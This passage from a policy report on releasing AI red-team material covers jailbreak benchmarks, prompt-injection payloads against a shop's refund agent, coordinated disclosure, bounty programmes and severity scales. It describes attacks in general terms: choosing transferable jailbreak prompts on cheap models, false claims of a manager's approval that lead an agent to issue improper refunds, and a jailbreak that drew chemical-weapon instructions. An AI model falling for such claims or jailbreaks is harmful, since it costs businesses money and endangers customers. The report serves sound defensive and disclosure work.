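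4. Select the 500 best prompts and use them to test other models.

In the single-message version, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models not used in the selection, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool. Choosing only the strongest prompts left out 22.5% of the original requests. A method that first chose one prompt for each request covered them all, and its prompts still succeeded 80.3% of the time.

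A team can produce a new edition by adding new attacks or models, or by repeating the process with different random choices. Developers who had trained on the old prompts would then face new ones. They could still prepare by running the published attacks themselves, but this would expose their models to more variety than a fixed list would.

Replacing the prompts does not prevent misuse. Zhang and colleagues selected their prompts using four inexpensive models, and the prompts also worked on larger and commercial models. An attacker could do the same, testing prompts on a laptop or a rented server before sending any to the real target.

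### Treating publication as permanent

MLCommons assumes that nobody can recall results once they are public, so Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from each release rather than the typical harm. For each category, they asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked who would be likely to act on the information, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials.

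Maple and colleagues therefore made different plans for two of the most sensitive categories. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish more detail than a combined result for all models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each model in future, because child-safety experts said these would be useful to organisations working against such abuse.

MLCommons also accepted a member organisation's suggestion to publish individual models' results in each category only with margins of error, since a mistake in such sensitive results could do serious damage. The benchmark can't yet provide those margins, so Maple and colleagues withheld these results for all 11 categories.

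The small number of requests is one obstacle. Even if a model responded safely to all 24 requests in a category and the evaluator made no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's unsafe-response rate would be about 12%.

Compared with human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a conventional margin of error would account for the choice of requests but not for the evaluator's mistakes.

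The published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout the benchmark, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, even if every model were perfectly safe. But it flagged only 11.08% of responses without attacks, 18.65% with attacks, and 35.7% with the most successful type of attack. The evaluator must have had a lower false-alarm rate in the benchmark than on the human-labelled sample.

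A likely explanation is that the sample contained more difficult cases. It consisted of 859 responses generated from only 15 requests and 10 jailbreak attacks, while the benchmark may have contained more plain refusals, which are easier to judge. Whatever the cause, the true rise in unsafe responses could be larger or smaller than 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, and readers could not see why without the published error rates.

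The shop could meet the condition more easily. Its R1 oracle is ordinary code, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of attacks and the number of runs, both of which the shop can report.

### What secrecy costs other researchers

Supporters of openness object that secret prompts make results hard to reproduce or compare. For example, the Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn that the drop doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed. If the prompts were public, another team could run the old prompts on the new models to find out how much of the drop came from the models.

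Maple and colleagues similarly could not reproduce the attack success rates reported in some other researchers' papers. Some papers count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the response to achieve the harmful goal. Differences in models and settings also affected the results.

The need to keep its prompts secret also affected which models MLCommons tested. It left out closed models partly because it could not control whether their developers stored the prompts, and partly because the developers' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore has no results for the commercial models behind many widely used AI products.

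### Can an audit replace publication?

MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to its full evidence instead of publishing it. The evidence includes the attacks, prompts, responses, human labels and scores. An auditor with all of this could repeat the tests and look for errors that outsiders can't see.

Maple and colleagues report one such error. They had a rule against testing any model that had helped to write the attacks, but one attack used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that was also among the eight models tested. They found the overlap after running the tests, kept the result, and explained that it may exaggerate the model's weakness. An outsider couldn't have found this mistake, because the names of the attacks are secret.

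The only review reported so far is by a member organisation, which examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. This is useful, but it isn't an independent audit of the results, because the organisation belongs to the consortium and checking the attacks doesn't show whether the evaluator judged the responses correctly. Two of the tested models are Google's, and one of the report's authors works at Google DeepMind. This is a reason to involve an auditor with no connection to the consortium or the models, though it isn't evidence of bias.

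A convincing audit would rerun a random sample of the attacks, have people label the responses without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and publish how often the labels matched the verdicts. MLCommons could also publish digests of its evidence, as O'Connor does, so auditors could check that nobody had altered it since the results came out.

A good audit could replace publication as a way for readers to judge whether to trust the results, but it wouldn't let hundreds of researchers test their own defences on the same prompts. JailbreakBench allows this by publishing its prompts, which also makes them available to attackers and to developers who want to game the test.

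### What most papers do

Few research teams explain their decisions as thoroughly as MLCommons. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks and defences for language technology. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

Some papers may not mention disclosure because the researchers didn't know whom to contact. Many of the papers attacked old, freely available models such as BERT, for which this may be unclear. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either. The survey could count only what the papers reported, so it may have missed some teams that did warn developers.

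Researchers also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Several papers on defences claimed that their methods carried no risk or were impossible to misuse. Another acknowledged that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it.

The survey argues for publishing code as well as papers, on the grounds that criminals have a strong incentive to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents. It cites a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of a group of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only flaws that many attackers went on to use, so it exaggerates the danger of a typical disclosure.

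The speed of Fang and colleagues' system partly weakens the argument about time. But defenders still have to notice the paper, run the attack on their own system and work out how to stop it.

The survey recommends releasing working code when appropriate and explaining any decision to withhold it. It also raises the question of whether researchers who consider their code too dangerous to release should publish the paper at all. MLCommons would have good reason to publish, because its report is useful without the attacks. The question is harder to answer for a paper whose main contribution is a new attack.

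Conference rules do little to settle such cases. According to the survey, researchers who publish at major conferences must follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. The code gives general principles and leaves decisions about particular releases to the researchers. The survey found no strong field-wide requirement for ethics review, and the 41 papers that did not discuss ethics had all passed peer review.

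Conference rules also don't cover much of the work on attacks. Many papers on new methods appear as preprints, which anyone can read before peer review. O'Connor released AgentKillChain through a website and a code repository, where the only release policy was O'Connor's own.

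## How should a team decide what to release, and whom should it tell first?

A team that has to write its own release policy, as O'Connor did, can decide about each part of its test by asking six questions in order:

1. Is the weakness new?
2. How bad is the worst realistic result?
3. Does the attack transfer to other systems?
4. Can the owners of those systems patch it?
5. Who would use the release?
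6. Can the team undo the release?

The first two answers are sometimes enough to decide. If a technique is old and the worst result is mild, the team can publish without spending weeks on the other four questions.

### How to answer the six questions

To decide whether something is new, a team should compare it with what attackers can already get on the day of release. Anthropic does this in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

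Combining public techniques can produce a new attack, so a team should check whether its combination is public, as well as each technique in it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models.

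The worst realistic result is often larger than the loss in a single test. If a payload that wins an improper refund of $140 worked 15% of the time, someone who tried it once at each of 1,000 shops would collect about $21,000. Damage from breaking some rules is also harder to repair. A shop may recover a refund, but it can't undo showing a customer's address to a stranger, so payloads that break R2 (no showing one customer's data to another) call for more caution.

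A team can measure transfer by running its payloads on copies of the agent built on other models. It should try several, because models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A payload that transfers is more dangerous to publish but more useful to other defenders as a test.

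The question about patches applies to everyone exposed. The shop can enforce R1 (no refund above $100 without a manager's approval) in its refund tool this week, but every other shop has to build its own check.

The likely users matter because a team may be able to limit access to some of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a large programme of gated access, meaning release only to identified people who accept conditions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set for different users.

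| User's access | Runs that the safeguards blocked | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access, for analysing attacks and flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attack tests | 0 | 34 |

Gating can therefore greatly change what a tool does for different people, though these are the company's own figures. It also shuts out some defenders. Individual researchers can't currently get Red Team Access, and a review may take a few weeks. A small team has no staff to vet applicants, so it would need another organisation to vet them.

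A team can't recall a file once other people have copied it, but it can shut down a hosted testing service or publish a withheld file later. A team that is unsure should therefore begin with the narrowest release that would still help defenders, though some agents will go untested while it waits to release more.

### A decision for each part of the shop's test

Suppose the shop has now built the approval check into its refund tool and the identity check for R3 into its address tool. Suppose also that its tester has tried the nine payloads that broke R1 against copies of the old agent built on three other models, and that six worked on at least one of them. The shop could then decide as follows.

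| Part | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | Publish, with the control that stops it | Dishonest customers already know it, and other shops can copy the control |
| Seeds | Publish, in invented wording | They are ordinary customer requests |
| Mutation operators | Publish a list that describes them | Other testers can see which changes the test covered |
| Attack generator | Share with identified testers | It could write payloads for shops that have no approval check |
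| Payloads | Send to the affected model developers, and withhold from the public | Six of the nine transfer |
| Sandbox | Publish a generic version | An exact copy would let attackers practise on the shop's agent |
| Traces | Publish a few, without the customers' messages | They show how the rule failed |
| Oracle | Publish a version that gives only a yes or no | It contains no payload and gives no partial credit |
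| Scorecard | Publish after the fixes | It would otherwise point attackers to the weak rules |

What a team should do with the payloads depends on whether they work on other models. If none of the nine had worked on another model, publishing them after the fix would have endangered few people, though other teams would have learned little from them. Six did work on other models, so the developers of those models need to see them.

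The generator is the hardest to decide on, because withholding its code mainly stops people who couldn't build one themselves, including the owners of small shops. The sixth question settles it in favor of waiting, since the shop can still release the code in six months but can't take it back once it's out. By then someone else may have published an equally good generator, which would remove most of the reason for withholding this one.

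Before releasing the oracle, the shop should change it to add up small refunds for the same order. If the same code also monitors the live agent, the shop can keep a few extra checks private.

Gray Swan makes a similar division in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, publishing each model's results and the method behind them but keeping the test items private. Gray Swan says it withholds the items to keep them out of training data, and the same reason applies to the shop's nine payloads.

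The decision would be different if the tester had found that a particular kind of order number made the agent show other customers' records, and that hundreds of shops used the same software. The technique would be new and easy to copy, and no single shop could patch the flaw everywhere. In that case, the shop should withhold even a general description until the software's developer has fixed the flaw.

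### A decision that depends on unmeasured numbers

The answers to the six questions don't add up to a total score, and sometimes the benefits and harms of publication are close. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 5,000 companies run agents like the shop's, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. The shop publishes its tests, and 200 companies adopt them. Their chance of a breach falls to 3%, which avoids 200 × 0.02 = 4 breaches a year. Attackers also learn from the tests, so the chance for the other 4,800 companies rises to 5.1%, which adds 4,800 × 0.001 = 4.8 breaches. Publication therefore causes 0.8 more breaches a year than it prevents, even though each adopter's risk falls 20 times as much as each other company's rises.

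To find the number of adopters at which publication breaks even, let *N* be the number of companies, *f* the fall in an adopter's chance of a breach and *r* the rise for everyone else. With *n* adopters, the two effects are equal when

*n* × *f* = (*N* − *n*) × *r*,

which gives

*n* = *N* × *r* ÷ (*f* + *r*).

Here that is 5,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 238.1, so publication does more good than harm with 239 or more adopters. The table shows how much the result changes with the other assumptions when the number of adopters stays at 200.

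| Assumption | Breaches avoided | Breaches added | Net effect | Adopters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 more | 239 |
| Others' chance rises only to 5.05% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 fewer | 122 |
| Others' chance rises to 5.2% | 4 | 9.6 | 5.6 more | 455 |
| Adopters' chance falls only to 4% | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 more | 455 |
| Only the technique and oracle are public: adopters fall to 3.5%, others rise to 5.02% | 3 | 0.96 | About 2 fewer | 66 |

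The last row shows the benefit of deciding about each part separately. A smaller release protects each adopter less, but it can still do more good overall if it helps attackers much less.

A team should compare publication with gated access as well as with silence. In the original example, publication would prevent a net 1.3 breaches if 300 companies adopted the tests. Giving the same tests privately to only 65 companies would prevent as many, provided nobody leaked them.

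Nobody has measured any of the main inputs: how many owners of agents would adopt published tests, how much the tests would protect them, how much publication would help attackers, or how often agents suffer breaches now. The rise in breaches among non-adopters would be especially hard to measure. To detect a change from 5% to 5.1% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would have to compare two groups of about 750,000 companies each. The effect wouldn't be visible in the annual total either, because with 250 breaches expected among the 5,000 companies, chance alone would typically move the count by about 15 in either direction.

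The example also treats all breaches as equally harmful. If attackers used the publication mainly for small refund frauds, while adopters used it to prevent leaks of customer data, publication could be worthwhile with fewer than 239 adopters.

### How coordinated disclosure works

For material that could harm other people's systems, a team also has to decide whom to tell before it publishes. Coordinated disclosure grew out of a long argument between researchers who wanted to publish software flaws and companies that wanted to keep them quiet. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it during an embargo of perhaps a few months, and the researcher then publishes. The company has a reason to act during the embargo because it knows publication will follow.

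If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. It receives reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are ready.

This arrangement works only if the coordinator can identify the affected companies and each of them can produce a fix. For attacks on agents, often neither condition holds. A false claim of approval may work because of the model, the shop's instructions to it, or a refund tool that checks nothing. The model's developer can train the model to fall for such claims less often, and the maker of the agent software can offer an approval feature, but thousands of shops would then have to switch it on, and no coordinator has a list of them.

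Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is about 11% with 12 organisations and 63% with 100.

If a flaw has no clean fix, an embargo that waits for one may never end, but attackers may use the finding if the researcher publishes sooner. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process for reasons like these. A team can reduce the problem by releasing different parts of the finding on different dates. The shop could publish the technique and the approval check after 90 days, even if no model developer had finished retraining, because other shops could use the check immediately. It could keep the payloads private for as long as they worked.

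A 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows that disclosure can go badly without an agreed procedure. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials received reports within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak, and its severity remained in dispute. Anthropic has since restored access and added a way for researchers to report such jailbreaks.

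### Missing channels and broad confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find serious jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper, who works at the research organisation MATS, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says the developers listen to his reports but dispute the severity of the problems and set their own timetables for fixes.

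Barton-Cooper and Gleave make three main criticisms of how developers handle jailbreak reports. First, many developers have no official channel for them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, for example, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Second, where channels exist, researchers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement that can silence them indefinitely. Third, developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a severe jailbreak would damage their reputation.

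Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) bars participants from disclosing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic grades their reports using an internal rubric. The program pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic's other channels have different rules.

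| Anthropic's channel | What it covers | Who can report | When the researcher can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign the agreement | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an agreement but also without payment | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
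| General bug bounty | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Researchers who follow the policy, except those under sanctions | After Anthropic confirms in writing |

The details of the cyber programme come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who praise it as unusually open and want Anthropic to do the same for other kinds of jailbreak. They suspect that Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently because of pressure from the US government.

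They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a jailbreak on chemical or biological weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. In its general policy of May 2026, the company puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. An address is a weak channel, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under the general policy within three business days, but it's unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks sent to the separate address.

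Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can mark a reply as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it, and get no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixing jailbreaks requires such efforts, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

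Google and its critics may be thinking of different fixes. Developers can quickly train a filter to recognise a known attack, but making the model itself resistant may take much longer. Even if every fix took a year, Google would need the method to start work. Slow fixes are therefore a better reason for a long embargo than for having no channel to report attacks.

Developers do have reasons for confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main one, that criminals could use a jailbreak published before the fix. Anthropic's agreement also protects its set of harmful test questions and the details of its classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Both would help someone prepare an attack. Anthropic has argued that a well-paid, legitimate channel gives people less reason to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

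These reasons are weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. One still applies, because a jailbreak fixed on one company's model may still work on another's. But that is also a reason to let the researcher warn the other company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether researchers may do so. They also suggest that a developer may stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it for negligence, but they offer no direct evidence that this has led a developer to ignore a report.

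### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their severity criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
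- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences with one another.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house. It would check who submitters are, grade every report by the same criteria, notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers pay into, and report how long each developer took to fix its models.

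The first change matches the decision to publish the technique from the shop's test but withhold the payloads. The clearing house would solve the problem of reaching many developers, but it would not reach thousands of shops, and criminals would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write from experience, but organisations like FAR.AI could gain work if developers relied more on outside experts.

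### Shared scales for severity

A shared scale would help developers and researchers agree on how urgent a report is. Anthropic's draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
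- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add up the scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one before. They can then raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but never lower it.

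A researcher who publishes a jailbreak before it is fixed may raise its severity rating on this scale. A technique can score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public.

Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a framework with four factors very similar to Anthropic's. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. A common scale would make it harder for each developer to apply its own standard, but the developers would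 still control the scale through their industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no single company controls.

Neither scale would help much with R1, because both are for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers cover excludes fraud and scams that don't involve malware or other hacking. The shop can use the four axes to organise its own judgement, but there is no agreed way to rate a trick that obtains improper refunds.

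### Sending one report to many organisations

Researchers have proposed shared reporting for several years. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper with 34 authors that called for standard reports, legal protections for researchers and better coordination. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one of the proposals as a central body that would tell developers about flaws likely to affect several systems.

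FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released in July 2026, puts part of this into practice. The paper that introduces it, *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that organisations rarely pass reports on to others who need them. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write that a researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen developers might spend a day or more filling in forms.

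FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that apply. The system then suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them. When it was released, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, the researcher could download the finished report and send it.

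CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports go into VINCE, the centre's existing system for software flaws. Experts from CERT/CC and a separate AI security team review each report. If a report warrants action, they contact the affected companies and can give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw.

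That suits a flaw in agent software, which has a known developer and numbered versions, better than a general weakness, such as a model's tendency to accept a customer's claim to have a manager's approval. CERT/CC could still warn developers about such a weakness and publish advice, but it couldn't tell users which update would fix it.

### What the law means for publishing a generator

Releasing a generator raises a legal question that releasing a scorecard does not, because some countries restrict the supply of hacking tools. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires countries that join it to criminalise distributing a program designed mainly for computer crimes such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to use it that way. The convention exempts authorised testing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further and makes it an offence to supply a tool believing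 that someone is likely to use it for such a crime.

Neither text mentions AI agents. Lying to an agent to get a refund looks more like fraud than illegal access, while a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out private files is closer to hacking. A team has a stronger case that it intended lawful use if it releases a generator only to identified testers, for use on systems they have permission to test, than if it posts the code for anyone.

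Developers' promises not to take legal action offer limited protection. Under its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic won't take legal action over research that it judges to be in good faith and that follows its rules. The promise applies to research on Anthropic's systems and doesn't address distributing an attack tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that when a policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, such promises may not clearly cover them. The shop has less to worry about while it tests only its own agent, although its contract with the model's developer may still restrict adversarial tests.

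### Whom the shop should tell, and when

The shop can warn the people who are able to act first, and give each group only what it needs:

1. The tester tells the shop's own developer, who adds the approval check and reruns the tests.
2. The shop sends the six payloads that transferred to the developers of the models they worked on, with the traces and a proposed publication date. For Claude, it can use the email address in Anthropic's policy.
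3. If the weakness comes from shared agent software, the shop tells the software's developer. If several companies' software is affected, it also asks CERT/CC to coordinate, directly or through FLARE-AI.
4. The shop tells other shops it knows to be exposed how to build the approval check. They don't need the payloads to do this.
5. On the agreed date, the shop publishes the technique, the control, the oracle and the scorecard.

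If a model's developer doesn't reply, the shop can try a coordinator and still publish on the date it gave the developer. The payloads stay private, so publishing doesn't give anyone a ready-made attack, and other shops can protect themselves without waiting for the developer's reply.
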